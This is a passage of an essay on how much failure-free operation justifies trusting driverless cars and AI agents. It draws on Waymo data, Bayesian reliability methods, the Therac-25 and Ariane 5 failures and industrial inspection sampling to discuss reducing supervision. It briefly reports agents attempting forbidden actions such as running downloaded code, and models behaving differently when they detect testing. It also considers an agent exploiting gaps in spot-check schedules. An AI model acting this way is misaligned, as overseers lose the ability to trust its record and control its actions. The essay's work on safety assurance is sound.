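Two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, calculated in 2016 that a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 percent confidence, that it is no more deadly than human drivers (*With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*). American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and by the rule of three the required distance is about 3 divided by that rate. A single death would raise the distance to about 435 million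 miles.

*Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, concludes that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety with respect to deaths and injuries. It estimates that existing fleets would need to drive for tens or even hundreds of years, depending on the standard. Injuries are much easier to study than deaths because they are more common. RAND gives 78 injuries per 100 million miles for 2015, about 70 times the rate of deaths, so the equivalent distance for injuries is only about 4 million miles.

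### What Waymo's record supports

Waymo has now driven almost that far without a human driver. It reports 271.3 million such miles in five urban areas by the end of June 2026, up from about 220 million at the end of March (Waymo, 2026). At that pace, a fleet could cover 275 million miles in under a year and a half.

Waymo's record does not pass Kalra and Paddock's test, which requires miles without a death. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, and it says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. The test's figure of 275 million miles is also based on the national average death rate for all kinds of road, whereas Waymo compares its cars with people driving in the same areas on ordinary streets, excluding freeways.

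For less severe crashes, Waymo has enough data to compare rates directly. Its figures count every crash of the given type that involved one of its cars, whoever was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

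The evidence on injuries is strong. The rates imply about 180 crashes with an injury, where human drivers would have had about 1,020, and chance can't explain so large a gap. There were apparently about three serious crashes, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. At 95 percent confidence, the true rate could be high enough to produce about eight over the same distance, which would still be 87 percent below the human figure, if that figure is accurate.

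Human injury crashes are hard to count because people do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises its estimate of them. A mistake in that adjustment could change the exact percentage, but the advantage would disappear only if human drivers had less than a fifth as many injury crashes as Waymo estimates.

An independent study also found fewer crashes, although it covers only about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries. Researchers had to judge which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported. The results varied between cities, from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where there was little data. IIHS warns that the federal reporting system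 is not good enough to monitor a large expansion, partly because companies do not have to disclose how many miles their cars drive.

Cars with so few serious crashes probably also cause fewer deaths, but this is an inference from one type of crash to another. The cars could be very good at avoiding common serious crashes and still handle some rare, deadly situation badly.

Counting deaths also requires deciding which ones to include. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man, who was thrown against a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's published figures do not cover Dallas and stop in June. If they did cover this crash, it would presumably count, because Waymo includes crashes regardless of fault, although nothing in the police account suggests that the Waymo caused it. A single death can add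 160 million miles to a test, so people who want a particular result have a strong incentive to argue about such cases. It is therefore better to fix the rule in advance.

### Reliability that testing cannot show

Some standards are too strict for any realistic test to confirm. Zhao and colleagues suggest that carmakers may eventually aim for one fatal event in 10 billion miles. Ruling out a higher rate would take about 30 billion miles without a death, and a fleet that drives 50 million miles every three months would need 150 years to drive that far.

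Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made the general argument in 1993. As Zhao and colleagues summarise it, some systems must be so reliable that no feasible amount of failure-free operation could give enough confidence that they are. Littlewood and Strigini called this level "ultra-high reliability". Under this argument, such a system can still be safe and people can still have good reason to trust it, but that reason must come partly from something other than its operating record, such as knowledge of how the system works.

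### How a prior shortens the test

The zero-failure bound leaves out everything known before the test began, but Bayesian statistics can include it. An assessor first assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, based on what they believed before seeing the record. These probabilities are called a prior. The assessor then shifts probability toward the failure rates that make the record more likely.

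A good prior can greatly reduce the testing needed, but specifying a full prior means assigning a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people know enough to do that. Zhao and colleagues warn that assessors who pick a convenient mathematical curve may add assumptions they can't justify. These assumptions can determine the result when the record contains no failures, though they may hardly matter when it contains many.

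Suppose two assessors want to know whether a system fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, and both are 90 percent confident that it fails at most once in 10,000. The first assumes that if the system is not that reliable, it fails on one task in ten. After 50 tasks without a failure, this assessor is 99.9 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, because a system that fails on one task in ten would almost certainly have failed by then. The second assumes that the alternative is a system that fails once in 1,000 tasks. Such a system would usually complete 50 tasks without a failure, so this assessor's confidence rises only from 90 to 90.4 percent. The assessors reach different conclusions because they assumed different failure rates for an unreliable system, and neither had any evidence for the rate they assumed.

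### Assuming the least favourable prior

Conservative Bayesian inference addresses this problem by requiring only beliefs that the assessor can defend. In Zhao and colleagues' version, the assessor names a target failure rate and says how confident they are that the system meets it. Of all the priors that fit those statements, the method then uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system.

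With the same 90 percent confidence in a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, and a record of 1,000 clean tasks, the least favourable prior puts the whole 90 percent at exactly 1 in 10,000, because a system with a lower rate would have been more likely to produce the clean record. It puts the remaining 10 percent just above 1 in 1,000, because a system with a higher rate would probably have failed during the test, so the clean record would be stronger evidence against it.

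Among 1,000 systems that match this prior, 900 fail once in 10,000 tasks, and about 814 of those complete 1,000 tasks without a failure (900 × 0.9999^1000). The other 100 fail once in 1,000 tasks, and about 37 of those do the same (100 × 0.999^1000). Of the 851 systems with clean records, 814, or 95.7 percent, have the lower failure rate. The assessor can therefore be at least 95.7 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Under the zero-failure bound, a similar claim would require 2,995 clean tasks.

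The result depends heavily on the prior. The table shows how many tasks without a failure an assessor needs to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, depending on how confident they were at the start that it was at most 1 in 10,000.

| Confidence before the test | Clean tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts with weak confidence needs more testing than the zero-failure bound requires, while one who starts at 95 percent needs none, because they have already assumed the conclusion. Too much initial confidence inflates the final figure. If the evidence justified only 50 percent initial confidence instead of 90, the 1,000 tasks without a failure would support about 71 percent confidence, not 95.7.

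Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. If an assessor is 90 percent confident beforehand that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, the car must drive 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is only 10 percent confident, the car must drive 476 million miles.

Under this method, an assessor whose prior concerns a target failure rate of 1 in 10,000 cannot use a clean record to claim a lower one, however long the record becomes. The assessor has not stated how likely lower rates are, so the least favourable prior gives them no weight.

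Assessors can also go wrong by using the least favourable prior for one question to answer another. Suppose an assessor wants the chance that the next task fails after 100 clean tasks. Reusing the prior from the example gives about 1 in 5,500. But the least favourable prior for this question gives about 1 in 2,000. It puts the remaining 10 percent at a failure rate of around 1 in 100, which is high enough to matter but low enough that the system could still complete 100 tasks without failing. Zhao and colleagues stress that mistakes of this kind always make the system look safer than the evidence allows.

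### When a failure contradicts the prior

An unexpected failure does much more damage to a claim that rests on a favourable prior. Suppose one of the 1,000 tasks in the example had failed. Even if good systems fail at exactly 1 in 10,000, confidence in a rate below 1 in 1,000 drops from 95.7 to about 69 percent, because a bad system is about four times as likely to produce that record. The conservative answer is lower still. The assessor said only that good systems fail at most once in 10,000 tasks, so they might never fail, in which case a single failure would prove that this system was not one of them.

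Zhao and colleagues limit this effect for cars by assuming that no vehicle can be perfect, since a tyre or an engine may fail whatever the software does, but the effect remains large. With the 90 percent prior, showing that a car causes fewer than about four deaths per billion miles takes roughly 190 million miles if nobody dies, but 3.9 billion if one person does. Under this method, a company that treats the death as bad luck and keeps its original prior must therefore accept a test about 20 times as long.

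### What could justify 90 percent

Zhao and colleagues propose looking at similar systems that passed the same checks in the past and starting from the fraction that turned out to meet the target after long use. If 18 of 20 did, 90 percent is a natural estimate, but 20 systems is a small sample. At 95 percent confidence, the true fraction could be as low as 72 percent. An assessor should therefore start below 90 percent unless they have more cases or other evidence.

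Another source of a strong prior is a simple safety mechanism that engineers can verify separately. Proving that a car's machine-learning software will drive correctly is very hard, but the car may also have a basic backup that stops it safely when something goes wrong, and engineers can test that backup with established methods. The equivalent for an AI agent might be a sandbox that prevents it from reaching important data, whatever commands it tries to run. Such a mechanism supports a strong prior only about the harm it prevents. A sandbox that protects a database, for example, does not make the agent's code more likely to be correct.

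The mechanism also has to work as its designers believe. Amazon said that before the December 2025 outage, its coding agent Kiro had broader permissions than the engineers expected. A prior based on the permissions they expected would have been too optimistic, and a long run of harmless actions might not have exposed the mistake.

Simulation can add evidence about dangerous situations that rarely occur on the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and reports that its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, because Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to measure its death rate directly. But human drivers caused these crashes, so they could not include mistakes that only software would make.

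A supervisor's good impression of a system is a much weaker basis for a prior. A supervisor who feels 90 percent confident because of that impression has no evidence that such feelings are right nine times in ten. A supervisor who forms a prior by watching the first few hundred tasks also cannot count those tasks again as part of the clean record.

Even with a well-supported prior, the calculation leaves out some doubts. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in guidance on safety arguments for autonomous systems, recommend listing the ways an argument could be wrong and adjusting the overall confidence for them. They acknowledge that researchers have not settled how to do this numerically. A simple, cautious method is to count the confidence as zero if the assumptions of the analysis fail. With a 5 percent chance of that, the 95.7 percent in the example falls to about 91 percent, and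 no number of further clean tasks can raise it above 95 percent.

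## Why success under supervision may not predict success without it

When a supervisor checks a system's work, the system and the supervisor produce the record together. The zero-failure bound therefore applies to the pair, and the record may be a poor guide to how the system will do alone. The bound also assumes that someone notices every failure, that future tasks resemble past ones, and that the result of one task does not affect the next.

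### When the supervisor prevents the failures

Suppose an AI agent makes a harmful mistake in 2 percent of tasks, and its supervisor stops 90 percent of these mistakes. In 1,000 tasks, the agent makes about 20 mistakes. The supervisor stops 18, and the other two do damage. Someone who counts only the mistakes that do damage sees a failure rate of 0.2 percent. When the supervisor leaves, the rate rises to 2 percent, although the agent has not changed.

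Suppose an agent makes a damaging mistake on 2 percent of tasks, and a supervisor stops 90 percent of those mistakes. Together they have about a 55 percent chance of completing 299 tasks without damage. That record would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a failure rate above 1 percent for the two of them, but the agent alone would fail about six times in the next 299 tasks. The record is even more misleading when the supervisor is more careful. If the supervisor stops 99 percent of the mistakes, the failure rate rises a hundredfold when they leave.

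Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, describe this problem in their own software, which holds an agent's actions for approval and can stop asking about a type of action after enough approvals in a row. A person allowed every action in such a run. If that person was rejecting the bad ones, the run is evidence about the person's judgment. Taneja and Weber know of no way to work out the agent's unsupervised failure rate from these records alone.

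An organisation that knows how many actions its supervisors stopped, and what share of mistakes they catch, can estimate how many mistakes the agent made. The estimate is rough because people reject some actions for reasons unrelated to safety. Supervisors also prevent mistakes that never appear in a log, as when an early correction keeps an agent from working on the wrong files for an hour.

### Safeguards can hide a fault

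Equipment can hide a system's mistakes in the same way. The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which it gave massive overdoses, some of them fatal. The machine's maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had reused software from earlier machines. One of these, the Therac-20, also had independent circuits that monitored the beam and mechanical interlocks that kept the machine from running in a dangerous state. AECL left some of this hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied more on software for safety.

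After a software fault caused two overdoses in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, investigated whether his centre's Therac-20 had the same fault. Whenever a new class of students started using the machine, its fuses blew and its breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and then the problem disappeared for months. Borger found that the students triggered the fault by editing the settings in unusual ways. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off, so the fault was only a nuisance on that machine.

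The Therac-20's lack of injuries was therefore evidence that its software and circuits were safe together. Its blown fuses were evidence of faults in the software itself, but nobody had recognised this. AECL may not have consciously relied on the older machine's record, since its quality assurance manager apparently didn't know that the two machines shared these routines. But AECL's 1983 safety analysis assumed that testing and field use had reduced programming errors, and it left out any that remained.

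An AI agent's safeguards can also hide its behaviour. Taneja and Weber had an agent follow installation instructions for 53 add-ons, all of which included an action that many organisations forbid, such as downloading code and running it immediately. The agent attempted a forbidden action in 23 of the 53 runs (43 percent), and their software stopped it every time. The figure is high partly because Taneja and Weber chose add-ons with such instructions. Someone who counted only the forbidden actions that took place would see none, and would put the upper bound on their rate at 5.5 percent. A company should therefore count blocked attempts before it removes a safeguard that seems never to have been needed.

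### Failures that never enter the record

A supervisor who stops a system's mistakes makes its outcomes better than they would be without supervision. Mistakes the supervisor misses lead to bad outcomes, but the record still looks good because those mistakes aren't recorded. Suppose again that a system fails in 2 percent of tasks. The table shows how its record depends on the share of failures the supervisor catches.

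| Catch rate | Failure rate in the record | Chance that 100 tasks look clean | True failure rate that 299 apparently clean tasks rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0% | 13% | above 1.0% |
| 90% | 1.8% | 16% | above 1.1% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 37% | above 2.0% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 82% | above 10% |

If a system has a mistake rate of 2 percent and its supervisor catches only 10 percent of the mistakes, the record shows a failure rate of 0.2 percent. A good supervisor who stops 90 percent of the mistakes leaves a damage rate of 0.2 percent as well. The good supervisor has prevented most of the harm, while under the other most of it has happened unnoticed. A manager who sees only the 0.2 percent figure cannot tell which case it describes.

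An agent's record can also improve because its supervisor is catching fewer dangerous commands. The share that Anthropic's testers caught fell from about 17 to 5 percent. If reviewers' catch rate fell as much in real work, they would reject less than a third as many dangerous commands, and an agent that had not improved would seem more than three times as safe.

The Therac-25's own instruments did not reveal its failures. In the first Tyler accident, the display showed that the machine had delivered only six of the 202 units of radiation the operator had requested. The patient had received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the intended 180. The intense beam had overwhelmed the dose sensors, so they gave a low reading. The machine often stopped for minor reasons, so the operator pressed the key to continue, and the beam hit the patient again. Leveson and Turner note that patients'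 reactions were the only real sign of how serious the problem was.

Even these reactions did not always count as failures. In December 1985, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed an unusual striped burn after treatment. AECL told the hospital that its machine could not have caused the damage and that there had apparently been no similar cases, although it already knew about an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario. The staff attributed the injury to "cause unknown" and identified it as an overdose only after a second patient was injured about a year later. Until then, the clinic seemed to have a clean record, and AECL's denial of similar cases gave the staff less reason to doubt it.

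### New users, tasks and versions

The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients with the Therac-25 in the two years before its first serious accident. If nothing had changed, that record would have ruled out a serious failure rate above about 0.6 percent of patients. But the operator had become faster at typing, and the fault appeared only when someone edited the settings quickly. In both Tyler accidents, she had entered X-ray treatment by mistake and quickly corrected it to electron treatment. Part of the software did not register the change, which left the machine with inconsistent settings.

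AECL's engineers could not reproduce the error in the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine until the hospital's physicist told them to type quickly. The machine had not changed, but its operator had become faster with practice, and earlier use had hardly tested it at that speed. Users of AI agents may also change how they work as they gain experience, for instance by giving an agent longer tasks. They then judge how it will handle long tasks by its record on short ones.

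A system with a good record can fail when conditions change, as happened on the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996. The rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), its guidance units used nearly the same software that had worked well on the Ariane 4. But the Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, and a number related to that speed became too large for the software to convert to a 16-bit format, which cannot hold values above 32,767. The guidance unit treated the error as a hardware fault and shut down.

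The rocket's backup guidance unit ran the same software and had already failed for the same reason, less than a tenth of a second earlier. The main computer then treated the guidance unit's error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The calculation that caused the failures was useful to this rocket only before lift-off. The developers had kept it running into the flight because the Ariane 4 needed it, and they presumably thought it unwise to change software that worked.

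More successful Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the fault, because none would have produced a number large enough to trigger it. One ground test with simulated data from the Ariane 5's planned path would have exposed it, but the project partners had agreed to leave that path out of the guidance unit's specification. Leveson and Turner write that safety is a quality of the system in which software is used and "not a quality of the software itself".

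An AI agent's behaviour can also depend on the machine it is using. In one of Taneja and Weber's runs, the agent tried to install a program with Homebrew, a widely used installation tool. When this failed, it worked out that it was on Linux, then downloaded code from the internet and ran it. On a computer where Homebrew worked, the agent would probably have used Homebrew, and its user would have had no reason to suspect it would do anything riskier.

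Some AI models can also tell when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that this can make a test misleading. Good behaviour under test is then weaker evidence of how a model will behave in ordinary use.

Updates raise the same problem, because when a company replaces the model behind an agent, the agent's behaviour may change while the product keeps its name and reputation. Conservative Bayesian inference can show how much of the old record carries over. Suppose a car has completed the 69 million miles without a death that Zhao and colleagues require under their favourable prior. An assessor who is certain that a new version is no worse needs no further testing. One who is 99 percent confident needs the new version to drive another 19 million miles without a death, and one who is 80 percent confident needs about 170 million, more than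 twice what the original drove.

The same method works for an AI agent. Suppose an agent has completed 830 tasks without a failure, the number that an assessor with 90 percent initial confidence needed in the earlier example, and the developer then updates the model. If the assessor is 99 percent confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs to complete about 240 more tasks without a failure. If the assessor is only 80 percent confident, it needs to complete about 2,200 more.

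A new version with a good predecessor needs more testing than the predecessor did. The assessor had strong reasons to trust the old version before testing it, but is only 80 percent confident that the new one is no worse. Beyond a certain point, a longer clean record for the old version increases the testing the new one needs. The longer record makes it more likely that the old version was almost perfect, and the assessor has not ruled out that an almost perfect version has a much worse successor.

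### Why fewer takeovers may not mean a safer car

Companies that test self-driving cars with a human driver on board often record how many miles the car drives between takeovers. Takeovers are far more common than serious crashes, so trends in them show up sooner. Zhao and colleagues used 51 months of Waymo's data to predict future takeovers. They consider such predictions useful for planning tests but argue against using them to decide whether a car is safe.

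Whether a driver takes over from an automated car depends on the driver as well as the car. Drivers sometimes take over needlessly, because they don't trust the car in unfamiliar traffic or because the ride is uncomfortable. They also miss dangers that happen to end without harm. As the car improves, drivers probably become less aware of their surroundings and less ready to believe they need to step in.

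Suppose a test car gets into ten dangerous situations every 100,000 miles, year after year. In the first year, its drivers take over in nine of them. By the third year, they trust the car more and take over in only five. Takeovers have fallen by almost half, but the car is no safer, and drivers now leave five dangerous situations to the car instead of one. A company that wants good figures also has an incentive to reduce takeovers instead of danger.

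A trend can also mislead because it describes many versions of the software, while passengers ride in only the latest. Most updates improve the car, but one may introduce a serious fault. A forecast based on the trend will keep predicting improvement until that fault causes a failure.

Zhao and colleagues think takeover data could still help support a safety argument if researchers removed the needless takeovers and added the dangers that drivers missed. California has required companies to report takeovers during testing. It proposed replacing those reports with measures that, according to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), give "a more precise picture of safety-relevant events". The rules it adopted in April 2026 require companies to report more about collisions and to disclose how many miles their cars drive, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen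 Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

### Many similar tasks

If an agent successfully runs the same test command 300 times on the same project, whatever made the first run succeed probably made the others succeed too, so the 300 successes are not 300 separate pieces of evidence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how much this can matter, using a model in which each task's result can depend on the previous one.

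The model uses the overall failure rate and the chance that one failure is immediately followed by another. These are equal if task outcomes are independent, but the second is higher if failures tend to come in runs. The table applies the model to a system that fails in 1 percent of tasks.

| Chance that a failure follows a failure | Chance of 299 clean tasks | Clean tasks needed to match 299 independent ones |
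|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 5% | 299 |
| 50% | 22% | about 590 |
| 90% | 73% | about 2,960 |
| 100% | 99% | no number is enough |

When failures come in runs of about ten, as in the third row, the supervisor needs about ten times as many tasks. In the last row, every task has the same result as the first, so a long record contains no more information than a single task. Taneja and Weber likewise warn that the zero-failure formula gives a minimum number of clean tasks for an AI agent, because its repeated actions on the same project are related.

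Salako and Zhao consider it reasonable to assume that successive outcomes are independent when a system rarely has to act and both the software and its surroundings return to the same starting state each time. An emergency shutdown system in a power plant may meet these conditions, but an AI agent in a long session usually does not, because it keeps working with the same files and builds on its earlier steps.

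The usual calculation, which assumes that tasks are independent, is still cautious enough under some kinds of dependence. If testers alternate hard tasks with easy ones, a failure may usually be followed by a success. An unreliable system is then even less likely to produce a clean record than if tasks were independent. An assessor with slight doubts about independence can also use the usual calculation for a fairly short record, since Salako and Zhao found that allowing for those doubts made little difference at first.

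As a record of successes grows, doubts about whether the test tasks are independent matter more, and further successes can eventually reduce an assessor's confidence. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident that a system fails only once in 10,000 tasks. They assign a 5 percent chance to a failure rate of one in 1,000 with independent tasks, and another 5 percent to the same rate with test tasks so alike that they all succeed or all fail. Confidence in the lowest failure rate peaks at about 93 percent after about 2,000 tasks without a failure, then falls to 87 percent after 10,000 and below half after 30,000.

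Confidence falls because even the good system has only about a 5 percent chance of completing 30,000 tasks without a failure, whereas a system whose tasks are all alike could easily do so. Salako and Zhao suggest that such a record may mean the tests were too easy or the method of detecting failures was faulty. The assessor can investigate both possibilities by trying different kinds of task and checking some apparent successes by hand. They will learn more from this than from another 10,000 tasks of the same kind.

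## Rules for reducing supervision in steps

The failure rate at which a supervisor should start checking less depends on how much work a check takes and how much harm it prevents. The supervisor can also check only part of the work, for example by reviewing a sample of tasks or requiring approval only for dangerous actions. Factory inspectors have had rules for partial checking since the 1940s, and some of these rules also apply to AI agents.

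### When a check pays for itself

Suppose a check takes $0.50 of a supervisor's time, and a failure that gets through costs $5,000. If the check caught every failure, it would pay for itself whenever the failure rate was above 0.50/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Real checks miss some failures and therefore prevent less. The break-even failure rate, below which a check costs more than the losses it prevents, is

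break-even failure rate = cost of a check / (catch rate × loss from a failure)

Anthropic's paid testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands planted among their prompts. At that catch rate, checking is worthwhile only if the system's failure rate is above a break-even point of about 7.4 in 10,000. At a catch rate of 90 percent, the break-even point is about 1.1 in 10,000, so checking remains worthwhile for a much more reliable system. The table shows how many clean tasks a supervisor needs to see before concluding that the failure rate is below break-even.

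| Catch rate | Break-even failure rate | Clean tasks for a 95 percent bound | Clean tasks by Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 7.4 in 10,000 | about 4,100 | about 1,360 |
| 90% | 1.1 in 10,000 | about 27,000 | about 9,000 |

A supervisor who only wants to minimise the average cost can use Laplace's rule. The expected loss is proportional to the failure rate, so a best estimate of that rate is enough, provided Laplace's starting assumption is reasonable. The 95 percent bound is more cautious but requires three times as many tasks. With the better check, the extra 18,000 checks cost $9,000, a little less than the cost of two failures.

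These figures assume that someone eventually discovers every failure, even those the check missed. If missed failures stay hidden, both supervisors need a longer record. At break-even, each detects one failure in 10,000 tasks on average, because the catch rate times the break-even failure rate is always 0.50/5,000. To rule out a higher rate of detected failures, each needs about 30,000 clean tasks, so the supervisor with the weak check can no longer stop sooner.

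Under the formula, a check that catches little stops being worthwhile sooner, but improving it can save more than dropping it. Suppose the system fails 5 times in 10,000 tasks. Without any check, failures cost an average of $2.50 per task. The weak check reduces this to $2.16 but costs $0.50, for a total of $2.66, so dropping it saves $0.16. The better check also costs $0.50 but leaves only $0.25 in losses, for a total of $0.75. Improving the check saves $1.91 per task, about 12 times as much as dropping it. The better check would be worth making at any cost up to $2.25.

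The loss from a failure is often a guess, and a tenfold error in that guess changes the required record tenfold. The formula also leaves out what a supervisor learns from checking. A supervisor who stops checking altogether will not notice if an update makes the system worse, which is a reason to keep checking some tasks even when the average check is no longer worth the effort.

### Where to check within a long task

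When an AI agent does a task in many steps, its supervisor can also choose when to check its work. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat this as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people supervise real agents. When a result was wrong, people usually went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid everything from there. The researchers' model uses the time each activity takes and the chance that each step succeeds to find the checkpoints that minimise the user's expected time, working backwards from the end of the task.

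Suppose an agent takes ten steps of 20 seconds each and makes a mistake in step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps. If the user also checks after step 5, it has to redo only four, which saves 100 seconds. The user would find a mistake in step 9 at the end either way, so the earlier check would take time and save little.

Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. The model's checkpoints cut the average task time by 13.5 percent, from 265 seconds when people checked only at the end to 229 seconds. Tasks with early mistakes took about 29 percent less time and those with mistakes in the middle took 2 percent less, but tasks with late mistakes took 4.5 percent longer. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred the checkpoints.

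The experiment probably overstates the time saved in ordinary use. Each person saw six trials with a mistake and one without. At the success rates the researchers put into the model, about a third of tasks would contain no mistake, and checkpoints would only add time to those tasks. A more reliable agent would reduce the saving further, although the model would then schedule fewer checkpoints.

The model also assumes that people judge every checkpoint correctly. Once a user confirms a step, the model treats all the earlier steps as correct too, so a mistake the user missed would stay in the work. It also accounts only for time, although Zhou and colleagues suggest adding compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

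The same model could reduce supervision gradually by starting with a low estimate of the agent's success rate and raising it as successes accumulate, which would space the checks further apart. Zhou and colleagues did not test this. They did find that people are poor at setting the interval between checks by intuition. Participants expected the shopping task to need few checks because it seemed trivial, but agents often failed at it.

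### Dodge's rule for a production line

In 1943 the engineer Harold Dodge published a rule for deciding how much to inspect as goods come off a production line. *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011) describes the rule and its many later variants. The inspector begins by checking every item. After finding i good items in a row, the inspector checks only a fraction f of the items that follow, for instance by picking them at random. If the inspector finds a defect, they check every item again until another i in a row are good.

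If a share p of the items is defective, the share that the inspector checks in the long run is

F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

The inspector replaces every defective item found with a good one, so the share of defective items in the finished output is p × (1 − F). The table gives the results for i = 50 and f = 1/10, assuming the inspector never misses a defect.

| Items defective at the start | Share inspected | Defects in the output |
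|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 12% | 0.44% |
| 1% | 16% | 0.84% |
| 2% | 23% | 1.5% |
| 4.1% | 47% | 2.16% |
| 10% | 96% | 0.44% |

The output is worst when about 4.1 percent of incoming items are defective. If more are defective, the inspector rarely finds 50 good ones in a row and keeps checking nearly everything. If fewer are defective, there are fewer defects to miss. On average, therefore, no more than about 2.2 percent of the output is defective.

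Fifty good items can rule out only a defect rate above 5.8 percent, which would be poor evidence for ending inspection. Dodge could accept such a short record because the inspector still checks one item in ten and can reverse the decision. A supervisor likewise needs less evidence to switch to sampling an AI agent's work than to stop reviewing it entirely.

Reversing the decision takes time, though. If the defect rate jumps to 10 percent during sampling, the inspector will check 10 items, on average, before finding a defect. By then the line has produced about 100 items, and nine defects have got through. For the inspector to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one defect, the line has to produce 299 items. Dodge proposed choosing f by setting a limit on this kind of delay.

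Sampling also removes few failures from an already reliable system. If a system fails once in 200 tasks, the rule reduces failures only from 0.5 to 0.44 percent, so it is mainly useful for detecting when the system gets worse. A limit of 2.2 percent may suit cheap goods, but if each failure cost $5,000, it would allow an average loss of about $108 per task.

### If inspectors miss defects or quality changes

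The 2.2 percent limit holds only if inspectors catch every defect in the items they check. Suppose 10 percent of items are defective and inspectors catch only half the defects in the items they check. They will see 50 apparently good items in a row more often, so they will check 59 percent of items instead of 96 percent. About 7 percent of the output will then be defective, compared with 0.44 percent under perfect inspection, and this figure keeps rising as the system gets worse. Anyone who applies the rule to an AI agent therefore needs to measure the reviewer's catch rate first.

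Dodge also assumed that the defect rate stays the same over time. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that without this assumption the rule still guarantees a limit, but a different one, which is 15 percent when i = 50 and f = 1/10. A production line would reach this limit if it made only perfect items while the inspector checked everything, and only defective ones once sampling started. On average, the tenth defective item would be the first one sampled, so nine would get through. The line would then make 50 perfect items before sampling started again, so 9 of every 60 items would be defective ones that got through.

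Hryniewicz reports that critics consider this case unrealistic because it would take an "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector. It is less far-fetched for AI, since some models can recognise when someone is testing them. An agent might also be able to tell whether a person is approving its actions. The same pattern could arise unintentionally if users give an agent harder tasks once they have stopped checking everything. If tasks were selected for review at random after the agent had finished them, it would be harder for either the agent or the user to treat those tasks differently.

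### Softer and stricter switching rules

Dodge's rule can be disruptive because a single defect brings back full inspection. In 1951 Dodge and his colleague Torrey proposed a version in which the inspector keeps sampling after one defect and returns to full inspection only if another turns up soon, usually within the next i items. This tolerates isolated defects but reacts slowly to a sudden fall in quality, so they added another version in which the inspector also checks the four items immediately after a defect. These extra checks could help with AI agents if their failures tend to come in runs.

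Other versions have several levels of sampling. An inspector might go from checking every item to checking one in five, then one in 25, and return to more frequent checks when defects appear. Lieberman and Solomon proposed such a plan in 1955, partly because Dodge's rule requires more inspection than necessary when quality is very good.

A stricter version, which Belyaev proposed in 1975, makes it harder to leave full inspection. Under Dodge's rule, a defect during full inspection resets the count to zero, so the inspector again needs 50 good items. Under Belyaev's rule, each defect adds 50 to the number still needed. An inspector who needs 10 more good items and finds a defect then needs 59, because the defective item uses up one of the 10. When more than 2 percent of items are defective, the number still needed tends to grow faster than inspection reduces it, so a bad production line will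 usually stay under full inspection.

ISO 2859, an international standard for inspecting goods in batches, has separate conditions for relaxing and tightening inspection. Inspectors move from normal to tightened inspection after rejecting two out of five successive batches, which usually means allowing fewer defects in a sample of the same size. They return to normal after accepting five batches in a row. A supplier with a good record can qualify for reduced inspection, which uses smaller samples and ends after one rejected batch, but only if production is steady and the responsible authority agrees.

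The standard therefore requires the fastest response to a problem when inspectors are checking the least. This is sensible because a problem found in a small sample probably means there are others that nobody saw. When a supervisor reviews one task in ten, each failure they find suggests about nine more among the tasks they did not review.

### Counting an agent's approvals

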